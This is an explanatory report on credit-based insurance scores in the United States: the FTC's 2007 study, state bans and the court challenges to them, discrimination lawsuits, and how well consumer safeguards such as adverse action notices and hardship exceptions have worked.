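### Theories about why scores work

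The FTC considered several explanations for why credit history predicts claims. The one most favorable to insurers was that people who are careful with money are also careful with their cars. Some research in behavioral economics partly supports this, having found that people who take risks in one area of life often take them in others.

Patrick Brockett, who had worked on the University of Texas study, and his colleague Linda Golden took this idea further in a 2007 journal article. They argued that biological and psychological traits influence how much risk people take with both money and cars. Claims Journal reported in November 2007 that Golden told an audience that "biochemistry influences personality" and that this may help explain why credit scores predict claims. But the FTC noted that the article connected studies of financial behavior with driving studies of different people. Even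 if biology affects both kinds of behavior, such studies can't show that the people who take risks with money are the same people who drive badly.

Other theories were about people's circumstances rather than their character. Money worries may distract drivers, and people short of cash may be more willing to claim for small damage. Households with low scores may share one car among several drivers, so it covers more miles. The FTC couldn't test mileage properly because it knew only whether a car was driven more or less than 7,500 miles a year, and it didn't know even that for more than a quarter of the cars.

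Car maintenance was the only explanation the FTC tested. If people with low scores crash more because they can't afford repairs, the link between scores and claims should be weaker for new cars, which have had less time to wear out. The FTC split the cars into three age groups and compared property damage claims. Among the oldest cars, customers in the lowest tenth of scores cost 1.81 times as much as those in the highest. The figure was 1.64 for middle-aged cars and 1.68 for the newest. Poor maintenance may therefore explain a little of the link, but not most of it.

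The FTC endorsed none of the other theories, which were untested. Consumer and civil rights groups were angry that it had discussed carefulness at all. In the Consumer Federation of America's *Consumer and Civil Rights Groups Reject Federal Report on Insurance Credit Scoring* (2007), one of them dismissed the link between credit and responsibility as "blaming-the-victim psychobabble". The groups also argued that if insurers didn't have to show a meaningful connection, they could set prices by hair color. An insurer would first have to show that hair color predicted claims, but if it did, the FTC's findings would not explain why credit history was a more acceptable basis for prices.

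Insurers later produced better evidence on driving. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association (2021) used data recorded in customers' cars to compare credit scores with hard braking and hard acceleration, both of which are associated with costlier claims. It found that people with low scores did more of both. The recordings ran from January 2017 to June 2019, according to United Policyholders' *Insurers Say Data Shows Low Credit Scores Predict Risky Driver Behaviors*. The association is a trade group with an interest in the answer, but its findings suggest that readiness to claim is not the whole explanation, because the recordings don't depend on whether anyone files a claim. The data can't separate carelessness from stress, since a worried driver may also brake late.

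### Who chose the data

The critics' main complaint was that insurers had chosen the data. Allen Fishbein of the Consumer Federation of America compared the report to a study of smoking based on data selected by tobacco companies. Pamela Jones Harbour, the commissioner who voted against the report, objected in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Pamela Jones Harbour* (2007) that the FTC had accepted the data insurers were willing to give. The FTC can order companies to answer questions under oath, and it had recently sent such orders to 99 oil companies for a report on gasoline prices.

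The FTC couldn't tell which insurer each record came from. The consultants who combined the files had deleted some entries at random so that gaps in the data would not identify a company. The records also lacked some information that insurers had used to put customers into risk groups. Harbour added that the highest-risk drivers were probably underrepresented, and that with such incomplete data the proxy effect might be larger than reported. She also thought the report described what a theoretical insurer would charge instead of what real customers paid.

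Majoras, Kovacic and Rosch (2007), the three commissioners who defended the report, replied in *Study of Insurance Scores Pursuant to Section 215* that the reliability of the data mattered, not how the FTC had obtained it. They pointed out that the insurers had given written assurances in March 2007, and that a company could face criminal charges for submitting false data. They also argued that insurers couldn't have skewed the findings on race because they didn't know their customers' race. ChoicePoint's claims database, which the FTC had obtained by compulsory order, and the Texas study, which used data the state had demanded from insurers, both showed the same relationship between scores and claims.

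This reply is convincing on whether scores predict claims, because several sets of data agreed, but less so on the size of the proxy effect. Texas had not put race into its model, so its results can't confirm the FTC's figures of 1.1 and 0.7 points. The FTC could use ChoicePoint's database to find false claims records, but not to check whether the five insurers' customers were typical, because it looked up those same customers. ChoicePoint also sold the score that the FTC was testing. Still, Harbour had no evidence that better data would produce a larger proxy effect rather than a smaller one.

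Her point about real prices was stronger. Congress had asked how scores affected what people could afford, but the FTC used predicted claims to answer. How closely those predictions matched actual prices depended on how insurers used scores, and the Texas department had found enormous differences in how much insurers charged people with poor scores.

### The home insurance report

In July 2007 the FTC said it expected to send Congress a separate report on home insurance in early 2008. Three Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee, Mel Watt, Barney Frank and Luis Gutierrez, asked the agency to compel insurers to supply the data this time, according to PropertyCasualty360's *FTC to Require Data for Homeowners Credit Study* (2008). At a hearing that October, Commissioner J. Thomas Rosch defended the car report but promised that the FTC would use compulsory orders for home insurance,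 so that the public could have confidence in the result.

The work went slowly. The FTC authorized the orders in May 2008, asked for public comments, and sent the orders in December 2008 to the nine largest private home insurers, which together held roughly 60 percent of the market. In its comments, the Center for Economic Justice urged the FTC to collect data on applications as well as policies. David Snyder of the American Insurance Association told Insurance Journal (2008) that his members had serious concerns about how the FTC would protect so much customer data. The FTC later approved another procedure for submitting it.

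The FTC may never have finished the study. The agency's 2007 figures for the proxy effect cover only car insurance, although Monaghan had found larger differences between customers with good and bad credit in home insurance than in car insurance.

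## Which bans survived and which courts struck down, 1980s to 2026

The FTC's 2007 report did not lead to a federal ban, so the decision stayed with the states. The number of states that ban credit-based insurance scores depends on what counts as a ban. In January 2024 the NAIC (2024) listed eight: California, Hawaii, Maryland, Massachusetts, Michigan, Nevada, Oregon and Utah. Heller and DeLong (2023) counted only California, Hawaii and Massachusetts for car insurance in *The One Hundred Percent Penalty*, a report for the Consumer Federation of America.

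The state laws in the NAIC's 2025 table explain much of the difference. Utah lets car insurers use credit to lower a price, or to set one if they also consider other factors. Oregon stops insurers from canceling or refusing to renew a policy because of credit but lets them use it to set prices. Nevada's ban was a pandemic measure that expired in May 2024.

### Bans older than the dispute

Hawaii's ban, which is still in force, is the simplest. The state's insurance code, enacted in 1987, forbids car insurers to base a rating plan on a person's "credit bureau rating". Fair Isaac's first car insurance score came eight years later, so few drivers can have lost a discount when the ban began.

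California's ban comes from Proposition 103, a ballot measure that voters approved in 1988, though no statute names credit as a forbidden factor. Under the measure, car insurance prices must depend mainly on driving record, miles driven and years of experience, and insurers may use another factor only if the insurance commissioner has adopted it by regulation. No commissioner has adopted credit. In most states, by contrast, the regulator has to find a legal reason to stop a new factor. California insurers also need approval before they change their rates.

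Massachusetts controlled prices even more tightly. Until 2008 its commissioner fixed car insurance rates for the whole market, without using credit. When the state let insurers compete that April, it issued a regulation banning the use of credit, and the ban is now in statute too. Car insurers there may not use credit information to set rates or to refuse, cancel or decline to renew a policy.

Since 2002, Maryland law has barred home insurers from using credit to set prices or refuse customers. Car insurers may use credit to price a new policy, but not to refuse an applicant or raise the premium at renewal. If a driver's credit falls sharply, their current insurer therefore can't charge them more because of it, but a new insurer may charge much more.

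New Jersey regulators had kept credit-based scores out of car insurance, but in 2004 the state's insurance department issued a bulletin that permitted them with consumer protections. Insurers there still may not assign an applicant to a price tier based solely on a score, education or occupation.

In November 2006, Oregon voters rejected by nearly two to one a ballot measure that would have banned the use of credit in setting premiums. The industry had spent $5 million campaigning against it.

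### Michigan's ban by rule

Michigan also had a closed list of permitted factors. *Insurance Credit Scoring* (Layman, 2003), an analysis for the state senate, traces the list to a 1978 ruling that the usual three-part standard for rates was too vague. The legislature responded in 1979 by specifying the factors that insurers could use to set car and home prices, and credit was not among them. To add a factor, an insurer had to show at a hearing that, among other things, the factor would encourage customers to reduce their risk. White (2008), in *Insurance Institute of Michigan v Commissioner*, quoted the state regulator's report that no insurer had ever asked for such a hearing on credit.

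Insurers found another way to use credit. A law from 1996 (according to Layman) or 1997 (according to the state supreme court) let them offer discounts based on factors outside the list, if the discount plan reflected "reasonably anticipated reductions in losses or expenses". They began giving discounts for good credit, some as large as 70 percent, and raised their base prices to cover at least part of the cost.

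After complaints rose, the commissioner, Frank Fitzgerald, held six hearings in the summer of 2002. Consumers complained most often about secrecy. In December he reported that the discounts were legal and that scores correlated with claims, although it was not clear why. He also found that most insurers using scores penalized people with no credit history, including those who paid all their bills in full. He ordered insurers to file their formulas for public inspection and to rescore customers every year. None of his nine recommendations to the legislature was a complete ban.

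Michigan's new governor, Jennifer Granholm, wanted to ban insurance credit scoring. Legislators introduced two bills for a ban in February 2003, but neither became law. In 2004 the state's insurance commissioner, Linda Watters, proposed a ban by administrative rule. More than 400 people came to her hearings and more than 800 sent written comments. A joint committee of the legislature objected in February 2005 that she was exceeding her authority. Legislators introduced bills to rescind the rule but gave up when Granholm signaled she would veto them.

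The rule would have banned scores starting in July 2005 and required each insurer to cut its base prices so that its total premium income stayed the same. For example, a hypothetical insurer has 1,000 customers and a base price of $1,000. The 500 customers with the best scores pay $500, another 300 pay $800, and the other 200 pay the full price. The insurer collects $690,000, so under the rule it would cut its base price by 31 percent and charge everyone $690. The 500 customers with the best scores would pay $190 more. Everyone else would pay less, including the 300 who used to get a smaller discount.

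The insurer Frankenmuth gave the court figures that fit this arithmetic. It said 89 percent of its car customers received a credit discount but estimated that only 43.5 percent would pay more under the ban. For home customers, the figures were 91 and 68.1 percent.

Insurers sued four days after the rule was filed, and a trial judge blocked it in April 2005. On appeal, each of the three judges wrote a separate opinion. The commissioner also tried rejecting insurers' rate filings individually, arguing that credit scores were inherently unfair, until the trial judge stopped that too. On July 8, 2010, the state supreme court ended the case by ruling 4–3 against the commissioner.

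Corrigan (2010) gives the majority's reasoning in *Insurance Institute of Michigan v Commissioner, Financial & Insurance Services*. The commissioner had argued that a discount for a fire extinguisher is different from one for good credit, because an extinguisher limits fires while a score only moves costs from some customers to others. State Farm had itself testified that scores did not change the total premium that insurers collected. Corrigan answered that the discount law refers to the losses of "an insurer", and that one company can reduce its own losses by using discounts to attract safer customers, even if the industry's losses stay the same.

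Chief Justice Marilyn Kelly, dissenting, used the commissioner's example of an insurer that needs to collect $900 from three groups. It charges each group $300 without credit scores, or $200, $300 and $400 with them, and collects $900 either way. She concluded that scoring was in effect a rating factor that the legislature had left off its list. Corrigan objected that the example assumes the insurer's losses don't change when it offers discounts.

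Both arguments have some force. An early user of scores can attract safer customers, as Progressive's rivals found out. But once nearly every insurer uses them, that advantage mostly disappears and the discounts have the effect Kelly described. Corrigan's reading follows the wording of the statute more closely, but it makes the 1979 list much weaker, because almost any factor that predicts claims could qualify as a discount.

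The justices also disagreed about whether scores were "unfairly discriminatory". Corrigan thought they were not, because they correlated with claims. One insurer, Farm Bureau, had recorded 28 claims per hundred cars among customers with the worst scores and 20 among those with the best. The commissioner argued that errors in credit reports made scores unreliable, but the federal study the commissioner relied on had found too little information to say how common errors were. Corrigan added that the state itself had spent more than $250,000 on credit reports in 2009.

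Kelly thought the court should have deferred more to the commissioner's judgment when the evidence conflicted. She pointed out that the companies' own figures compared claims by score alone, the weakness that later studies had tried to fix. In Miller and Smith's graph for Michigan, the third-best group of scores had one of the highest claim rates. Miller replied that Michigan's no-fault law makes property damage claims about a fifth as common as elsewhere, so his graph had too few claims to show a clear pattern. He added that the other five types of cover did show the link. By 2010 there was strong evidence that scores predicted claims, and Kelly's doubts about it were the weakest part of her dissent. Her better argument was that the decision belonged to the commissioner, because the legislature had given the commissioner broad power to make rules that served the code's purposes.

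Michigan's legislature later passed its own rules, which let insurers use credit information in pricing, with disclosure and exceptions for misfortune, but not to refuse or cancel a policy. The state's 2019 overhaul of car insurance law also banned using an individual's "credit score" to set car rates. Read narrowly, that ban covers only lenders' scores and leaves insurance scores legal. Heller and DeLong leave Michigan off their list, which fits that reading.

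### Washington's two bans

In 2021 Washington's insurance commissioner, Mike Kreidler, supported a bill to ban credit scores, but it did not pass. On March 23 he banned them with an emergency rule for car, home and renters' insurance. He argued that the pandemic had made credit reports unreliable, because federal law protected the credit records of some people who fell behind on payments but not others. He also disliked scoring in general, and the Chronicle's *New rule forces Washington residents with good credit to pay more* quotes him objecting to "boiling everybody down to an algorithm".

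Insurers' associations sued. In April a county judge refused to suspend the rule, finding them unlikely to win, and the rule took effect on June 20. But on October 8 the court ruled for the insurers. Insurance Journal's *Commissioner's Credit Scoring Ban* reported the associations' view that credit had caused no emergency to justify skipping the usual public notice and comment.

Kreidler then adopted a ban through the normal procedure in February 2022. It was due to start on March 4 and last until three years after the state or federal pandemic emergency ended, whichever came later, Insurance Journal reported. The insurers sued again, and the court suspended the rule while it considered the case.

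That summer Judge Indu Thomas found that Kreidler had followed the correct procedure and had not acted arbitrarily. But he had relied on his general power to prevent unfairly discriminatory rates, and she ruled that this power could not override a specific law allowing insurers to use credit. Washington's statutes restrict scores in much the same way as the NCOIL model, and the court treated those restrictions as proof that the legislature had permitted scoring.

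Thomas was otherwise sympathetic to the ban. Insurance Journal reported that she found credible information in the record that using credit scores is discriminatory. According to the Washington Office of the Insurance Commissioner (2022), she spoke of an "undeniable link between race and poverty" and said the rule did protect people from discrimination. She was describing disparate impact, which the rating laws alone do not forbid.

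Senator Mark Mullet, who chaired the committee responsible for insurance, had told the court that banning an actuarially sound practice on social grounds was "uniquely the province of the democratically elected legislature". Kreidler did not appeal, and the final order of August 29, 2022, ended the ban. In Texas in 2005, José Montemayor had reached a similar view of his own powers without being sued.

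### The pandemic rule that survived

Nevada's regulator adopted a narrower rule that, from December 2020, barred insurers from raising a price because a customer's credit had worsened after March 1, 2020. Insurers could still use older credit information and lower a price when credit improved. The rule was to end two years after the state's pandemic emergency ended, which made its end date May 20, 2024.

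NAMIC, the mutual insurers' association, sued, and the state supreme court upheld the rule in February 2023. The opinion in *National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies v. State of Nevada* (Pickering, 2023) distinguished the rule from Michigan's "total ban". NAMIC argued that the legislature had already dealt with misfortune by letting customers ask for individual exceptions, and that "unfair discrimination" covered only traits such as race and religion. Pickering rejected both arguments. The legislature had forbidden scores that would "lead to unfair or invidious discrimination", and treating two people with the same risk differently because one had lost a job in the lockdown could be such discrimination.

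The regulator won partly because NAMIC chose not to challenge its evidence that the pandemic had disrupted the link between credit and claims, so the regulator never had to prove this in court. The rule treated every change in credit during that period as unrelated to expected losses. *In Nevada, Pandemic Sunsets but Novel Powers are Preserved* (Federalist Society, 2023) argued that the decision gave the agency considerable power to ignore the statute it was supposed to carry out.

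The ruling also gave customers less in practice than in law. A lower court had struck down the part of the rule that ordered refunds for increases in 2020, and the supreme court had suspended the rest during the appeal. When the supreme court ruled, the rule had only 15 months left.

### Suing over discrimination

Customers could also challenge scores under federal civil rights law, without waiting for a legislature or commissioner to act. Their main obstacle was the McCarran-Ferguson Act, under which a federal law that is not specifically about insurance does not apply if it would impair a state's insurance laws.

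In *Dehoyos v. Allstate*, Black and Hispanic customers claimed that Allstate's scoring led it to charge them more than white customers. Allstate argued that the McCarran-Ferguson Act blocked the suit. In 2003 a federal appeals court disagreed by two votes to one, because Allstate had not identified a state law that the suit would impair. The parties settled before any court decided whether the scoring formula had broken the law. Under the terms, which a judge approved in 2007, Allstate agreed to replace the formula and make modest payments to eligible customers.

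Patrick Ojo, a Black homeowner in Texas, sued Farmers under the Fair Housing Act after his premium rose even though he had filed no insurance claims. He alleged that the company's credit scoring had a disparate impact on minorities. In *Ojo v. Farmers*, the federal court asked the Texas Supreme Court whether Texas law allowed credit scoring with such an impact. The Texas court answered in 2011 that it did, as long as the insurer did not use race itself. Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act, that answer defeated Ojo's Fair Housing Act claim.

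The result depends on each state's insurance code. Pickering contrasts *Ojo* with a 2007 decision about Farmers in Tennessee, in which a federal judge read that state's ban on unfair discrimination as also covering disparate impact. Where state law clearly permits scores, it can defeat a discrimination suit as well as a commissioner's ban.

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to make enforcing disparate impact rules as low a priority as the law allows. An executive order can't repeal the Fair Housing Act, so private plaintiffs can still bring the disparate impact claims about housing that the Supreme Court allowed in 2015. But they can expect little help from the federal government, and the McCarran-Ferguson Act may still bar their claims. The Fair Housing Act doesn't cover car insurance, where customers usually have to prove that the insurer meant to discriminate.

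### Does it matter who made the ban?

The record suggests that early bans and bans by legislatures last, and that late bans by officials fall. Most of the cases fit.

| State | Who acted | When | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii | Legislature | 1987 | In force for cars |
| California | Voters, then commissioners | 1988 | In force for cars |
| Massachusetts | Commissioner, later the legislature | Before 2008 | In force for cars |
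| New Jersey | Regulator | Before 2004 | Dropped in 2004 |
| Maryland | Legislature | 2002 | In force for homes, with limits for cars |
| Michigan | Commissioner | 2005 | Court struck it down |
| Oregon | Ballot measure | 2006 | Voters rejected it |
| Nevada | Regulator | 2020 | Court upheld it; expired in 2024 |
| Washington | Commissioner | 2021 and 2022 | Court struck down both |
| Michigan | Legislature | 2019 | In force for "credit scores" in car rates |

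Timing alone does not explain the results. New Jersey's early ban did not last, and Michigan's legislature passed a limited one long after credit scoring had become routine. Early bans did have a political advantage over Oregon's because they took away few discounts.

Whether an official or a legislature acted matters more, but Nevada is an exception, and California and Massachusetts relied on officials for years. Officials needed a statute that gave them room to act. California's commissioners could keep credit out by doing nothing, because the law required their approval first. Nevada's regulator used a clause against unfair discrimination in the state's credit law to impose a temporary limit. Officials in Michigan and Washington lost in court because they tried to prohibit outright something that another state statute allowed. Ten cases are too few to prove a rule, but no court in the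 table struck down a ban on the ground that scores predict claims and must therefore be legal everywhere.

### Who paid more and who paid less

Washington's interruption of credit scoring should have been a good test, because the state required insurers to keep their total premium income the same. In May 2021, insurers told Kreidler that at least 1.3 million policyholders would see their prices change. According to the Washington Office of the Insurance Commissioner's *Over 50 insurers meet deadline to comply with emergency rule on credit* (2021), some would pay up to 60 percent less. PropertyCasualty360's *Emergency Order Regarding Credit Scoring* (2021) reported that Kreidler expected increases and decreases to be about equal. The insurers' associations later said that more than a million residents were paying more.

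The most repeated figure comes from *The impact of the credit-based insurance score ban in Washington* (2021), a flyer against the ban. It includes a chart from a presentation by Kreidler's office in which 60.9 percent of customers paid more and 39.1 percent paid less, with increases of 10 percent or more for almost a fifth. The chart covered a single unnamed company, but a few months later *Credit Scoring in Washington* (2022), from the agents' group PIA Western Alliance, reported it as the commissioner's finding that 61 percent of consumers saw their rates rise.

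One company's data can't represent a whole state, but its figure is plausible because it is close to the FTC's estimate that scores lowered predicted claims for 59 percent of drivers.

To get better numbers, Kreidler asked 136 insurers how their customers' premiums had changed, but only 12 replied, with 5.2 percent of the car insurance market between them. The great majority of the changes they reported were between $0 and $300, and more customers paid more than paid less, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Kreidler Makes Second Request for Credit Scoring Information From Insurers* (2022). Mark Sektnan of the American Property Casualty Insurance Association said the request was flawed because it did not separate the effect of the ban from changes such as a new accident, and would expose company data to competitors. Kreidler's office had similarly said in its own defense that credit explained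 only a small part of some increases it had investigated. Neither side produced figures that separated the causes, so the average increase or decrease due to the ban remains unknown.

Careful drivers with poor credit had the most to gain. Before the ban, they paid an average of $508 a year more in Seattle than similar drivers with excellent credit (Consumer Federation of America, 2021). The strongest evidence that the ban helped people like them comes from home insurance. *Pricing Protection* (Blonz, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) used 70 million policies linked to mortgages, treated Washington as a natural experiment, and found that the ban considerably weakened the link between credit and premiums. Insurers therefore did not recreate the same price differences with other factors, at least during the short time the ban lasted.

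Evidence about whether people could still get insurance is much thinner. The flyer says one Washington insurer, which it doesn't name, began to reject customers with no previous insurance after the ban. The FTC's earlier comparison of state programs for hard-to-insure drivers gives little support to either side's warnings.

Two sources link higher home insurance premiums in Maryland to its ban on credit scoring, but neither shows how much of the increase the ban caused. In 2003 Claims Journal quoted an opponent of a New York ban who said Maryland's ban had caused double-digit increases, "at least partially". The Michigan majority cited increases of up to 20 percent and one insurer at which about 75 percent of home customers paid more. It relied on a statement by the insurance company Westfield, which the plaintiffs had attached to a letter sent after oral argument. Home insurance was also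 getting more expensive across the country in those years.

Consumer Watchdog, the advocacy group whose founder wrote Proposition 103, estimated that Americans could save more than $350 billion over a decade if every state regulated car insurance as California does. The estimate covers California's whole system, including advance approval of rates, so it doesn't show how much of the saving, if any, comes from keeping credit out of pricing.

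## What each safeguard achieved in use, 2003 to 2026

Most states never banned credit-based insurance scores, so customers there depend on the conditions lawmakers placed on their use. By 2012, NCOIL had counted 28 states that had adopted some form of its model law, according to the Louisiana Department of Insurance. Several states have also added stricter rules.

A safeguard can stay in law for decades without having any effect. Customers may not know about it, regulators may not enforce it, or insurers may be able to comply without changing any prices. The table shows whether each safeguard stayed in law, whether anyone used it, and whether it changed prices or decisions. The entries on current law come mainly from the NAIC's June 2025 list of state rules.

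| Safeguard | Did it stay in law? | Did anyone use it? | Did it change prices or decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decision based solely on credit | Yes, in most states | Insurers comply by considering another factor | Hardly, except where the law also bars partial reliance |
| Notice with reasons | Yes | Insurers send notices, but customers seem to learn little from them | No evidence that it did |
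| New price after a credit report error | Yes | The few customers who find and dispute errors | Yes, for those customers |
| Hardship exception | Yes, and it spread | No published counts | Unknown |
| Prohibited inputs | Yes, with additions | Insurers comply | Hardly |
| Filing the scoring model | Yes, often in secret | Regulators, though they seldom objected | Rarely |
| Yearly counts of price changes (Arkansas) | No, gone by 2020 | Mostly defenders of scores | No |
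| Limits after the first policy (Maryland, Oregon) | Yes | Mostly automatic | Yes, for customers who stay |
| Discounts only (Michigan) | Later rules replaced it | Insurers raised base prices | Hardly |
| Highest price at most double the lowest (Idaho) | Yes | Automatic | Probably, at some insurers |
| 10 percent either way (Texas) | Never adopted | No | No |

### Relying on credit alone

Since January 2004, Texas law has barred insurers from refusing applicants solely because of credit, but insurers could comply by considering one more factor. When the Texas Department of Insurance reviewed insurers' filings at the end of that year, it found that credit still helped decide who got a policy. Insurers with 42 percent of the state's home premiums used credit to set prices or price tiers. Including insurers that used it only to accept or reject applicants, the share was 54 percent. Some companies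 had no scoring model but could still turn away anyone with a past bankruptcy, as long as they also considered another factor.

Minnesota's slightly different wording makes the rule much stronger. Car and home insurers there may not refuse or drop a customer because of credit "in part or whole", and Michigan has a similar rule. Adding a second factor doesn't help an insurer in either state. However, insurers can still quote some applicants a price so high that they go elsewhere, because both states allow credit in at least some pricing.

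### Notices and reasons

The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act requires an insurer to send an adverse action notice after an "increase in any charge" based on a credit report, but for years insurers and customers disagreed about what counted as an increase. Insurers argued that a new customer's first price couldn't be an increase because there was no earlier price to compare it with. Customers who sued two large car insurers, Safeco and GEICO, wanted a notice for everyone who didn't get the best price because of their credit.

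A federal appeals court ruled for the customers. PropertyCasualty360's *Arkansas Joins 12 States in Credit Scoring Challenge* (2007) reported that Arkansas and 12 other states urged the Supreme Court to uphold that ruling. The Supreme Court took a middle position in *Safeco v. Burr*, decided in June 2007. Justice David Souter's opinion held that a first price can count as an increase, but only if it is higher than the applicant would have paid if the insurer had ignored credit.

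The hypothetical driver from earlier would pay $1,320 if the insurer ignored credit and $1,056 with the best score. If a middling score brought the price to $1,254, the driver would pay $198 more than with the best score, but federal law would not require a notice because the price would still be below $1,320.

GEICO already compared each applicant's price with the price for a neutral score, and the court found that it didn't have to send the customer in the case a notice. Safeco had sent no notices to new applicants because it thought the law didn't cover them. The court held that Safeco was mistaken but not reckless, so it owed no damages.

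The Center for Economic Justice, a consumer advocacy group, complained that the ruling had made the definition ambiguous, and wanted states to require a notice whenever credit kept someone from the best price. Another weakness of the court's test is that the insurer largely controls the neutral price used for comparison. The higher it sets that price, the fewer notices it has to send.

The Center also argued that the standard industry reasons made the notices useless to the people who did get them. It wanted each notice to include the score, the customer's figure for each factor and the best possible figure. Under the FTC's published score, for example, a notice could state that six of the customer's accounts were above 75 percent of the limit and that the best possible figure was zero. By 2009 TransUnion had revised its reasons to include the best figure, so clearer notices were possible.

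Insurers' replies were mostly about who should get a notice and what it would cost, rather than whether customers understood it. The Texas Department of Insurance recorded that during the state's 2003 rulemaking, a commenter speaking for some insurers asked for a generic form on the use of credit because it would be cheaper. The department refused to require a notice for every customer whose credit kept them from getting the best price, because it considered the existing rules satisfactory. The Supreme Court made the best argument for the insurers, which was that most people don't get the best price, so under the customers' interpretation most people would get a notice and would soon learn to ignore it. This is a good reason not to send more notices, but it doesn't justify keeping them vague.

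There is little evidence that the notices taught customers much. By 2005, federal law had required insurers to send them for decades, yet most people still didn't know that credit could affect their insurance. In Texas, credit-related complaints fell from more than 600 in 2002 to about 300 a year. Most of that drop seems to have come before the state's new rules took effect in January 2004, so better notices probably don't explain it.

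### Errors and outdated reports

The rule that insurers must reprice a policy after a credit report error is more useful, because insurers have no choice but to follow it. But the customer first has to find the error and win a dispute with the credit bureau. One person told the Texas insurance department that this was a "Herculean" task, and the department agreed that it could be frustrating.

In 2011, Turner, Varghese and Walker of the Policy & Economic Research Council studied how often such disputes matter by asking consumers to check their credit reports and dispute anything that looked wrong. According to the Louisiana department's summary, disputes raised the credit score by 25 points or more for 0.93 percent of the reports and moved half a percent of the reports to a better risk tier. Ninety-five percent of consumers who filed disputes were satisfied with the outcome.

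The study used a score designed for lenders and counted only mistakes that people noticed and disputed, so it can't show how many insurance prices are wrong. But even a small share of wrong prices would affect many people. In 2006, Arkansas insurers wrote more than 1.8 million car policies priced partly on credit, according to Insurance Journal. One percent of those is about 18,000.

An accurate credit report can also be out of date, so insurers must update credit information every 36 months, with several exceptions. Under Arkansas's version of the rule, as published on the legal reference site FindLaw, an insurer may skip the update if the customer is already in its best price tier or if it reviews the customer on other factors instead. Texas strengthened its rule in September 2025. Insurers there must now adjust the premium to the updated score, and customers can ask once a year for a new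 price based on their current credit.

The right to request a new credit check each year mainly helps people who know that their credit has improved and that their insurer uses it. The District of Columbia tries to address this by requiring insurers that don't check credit every year to tell all their policyholders about the right.

### The hardship exception

The exception for people whose credit was damaged by illness, job loss, divorce or similar events had spread to at least 19 states by 2025, according to the NAIC's list. New Jersey's regulator introduced its version by bulletin in 2009, without legislation.

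The versions differ in what they require of insurers and customers. In Texas and New Jersey, the insurer must either disregard the credit information affected by the event or assign a neutral score. Iowa and Kansas require only a "reasonable exception" and let insurers demand written proof at their sole discretion. In Louisiana, the customer must "clearly demonstrate" that the event unduly influenced their credit. Louisiana also covers people who personally guaranteed a business loan, which most other versions do not.

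Nobody can say how many people have benefited from the exception. In 2009 the Center for Economic Justice proposed that insurers record every request, the reason for it and the outcome, and report these to the commissioner. None of the state rules on the NAIC's list requires this. No state appears to have published figures on requests or grants, so there is no way to tell whether few people ask, insurers refuse most requests, or the exception works well.

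During the pandemic, regulators in Texas reminded insurers of the exception, and regulators in Maine told insurers to work with customers whose credit had suffered. Nevada already had an exception that covered job loss, but its regulator still barred insurers from raising prices because of worsening credit. That suggests the regulator didn't expect an exception granted on request to help everyone who needed it.

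### What goes into a score and who can see it

Legislatures have kept adding to the list of facts that a score may not use. Delaware's list now includes sexual orientation, gender identity and education, and Tennessee's includes education and occupation. Insurers can comply easily because credit-based scores did not use these facts.

Leaving a fact out of a score's inputs doesn't stop the score from predicting it. The Center for Economic Justice pointed out that scores predict claims without using claims as an input, so they can also predict race or income. The FTC's experiments support this, since removing race's contribution to the prediction barely changed the racial gaps in scores.

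The rule on medical debt has more substance, but it relies on medical codes, so it misses people who pay a hospital by credit card and then fall behind. Since January 2026, Oregon has also barred credit bureaus from reporting any debt that they know, or should know, is medical. That ban doesn't depend on how insurers treat the code, but it probably won't help people who paid by card either.

Most states also require insurers to file their scoring models with the regulator, but they differ in what else insurers must supply and who can see the model. The Arkansas Code's *Filing of scoring models or processes with State Insurance Department* requires insurers to include claims data that justify the use of credit, and it keeps the model confidential unless a court orders otherwise. Texas lets anyone see a filed model on written request.

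According to the Center for Economic Justice, regulators rarely acted on these filings, and by 2009 those in most states had never challenged or rejected a model. The Center is an advocacy group, but its account fits the record elsewhere, where regulators who disliked credit scoring tried to ban it rather than reject particular formulas.

A filed formula also doesn't show how an insurer turns scores into prices. The Texas department explained that two insurers could use the same model and treat the same person differently, because each has its own pricing rules. A score of 650 might be good at one company and average at another. The department needed the price filings to find out how much the effect of credit varied between insurers. State law required it to keep the companies' identities confidential in its report, so Texans learned how wide the differences were but not which companies to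 avoid.

In the states that published the models, most insurers kept using credit but with different models from those they used elsewhere, so publication did not reveal their formulas in other states. Nobody seems to have compared how well the public and secret models predicted claims.

### Arkansas counts who pays more

Arkansas collected more information on the effects of credit than most states did. Some people wanted the state to ban insurers from using credit in 2003, and legislators compromised by requiring insurers to report on its use every year. The Arkansas Insurance Department's *Bulletin No. 14-2004* (2004) told companies to report how many policies they wrote for each type of personal insurance, how many cost more because of credit and how many cost less. The department published the totals and kept each company's figures confidential.

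In 2006, 110 of the 178 insurers that wrote policies in the state used credit. They reported that it lowered the price of 31.2 percent of car policies, raised it for 9.8 percent and made no difference to the other 59 percent. The figures for homes were almost the same. By 2009 the companies that used credit wrote about 97 percent of personal insurance premiums. Across all types of personal insurance, 39 percent of customers paid less that year and 12 percent paid more.

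Defenders of scores cited these numbers. TransUnion, which sells insurance scores, cited the 2009 report as support for the practice. *Overview of Major Studies*, a summary of research favorable to scores, reported that nearly 55 percent of consumers got a premium decrease in the 2016 report. *Summary of Credit-Based Insurance Scoring Studies Issued Since 2005*, which is on the Oregon legislature's website, said the reports "consistently" found about 45 percent paying less and 13 percent paying more. That wording hides a large rise in the share paying less, from under a third to more than half in ten years.

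The counts leave out the size of each change, so a $5 increase and a $500 increase are treated the same. They also depend on what the insurer calls its normal price. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers and, because of their credit, 300 pay $600, 500 pay $800 and 200 pay $1,000.

| What counts as the normal price | Pay less because of credit | No effect | Pay more because of credit |
|---|---|---|---|
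| $800, the middle price | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| $1,000, the highest price | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| $780, the same price for everyone | 30% | 0% | 70% |

The prices are identical in all three rows. The insurer collects $780,000, so if it stopped using credit and kept the same income, everyone would pay $780. Compared with that price, 70 percent of its customers pay more because of credit, although most of them pay only $20 more. The insurer could also report that no one pays more because of credit, by calling $1,000 its normal price and everything below it a discount. The rising share of decreases in Arkansas might therefore reflect better credit, larger discounts or higher base prices, and the totals can't separate these.

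The counts leave out applicants whom insurers turned away, because they never became policyholders. The counts also don't show the race or income of the people who paid more.

Arkansas no longer requires the reports. The requirement is in the 2014 version of the state's *Use of Credit Information in Personal Insurance Act* but not in the 2020 version. The most recent credit report on the state insurance department's *Reports* page is from June 2017.

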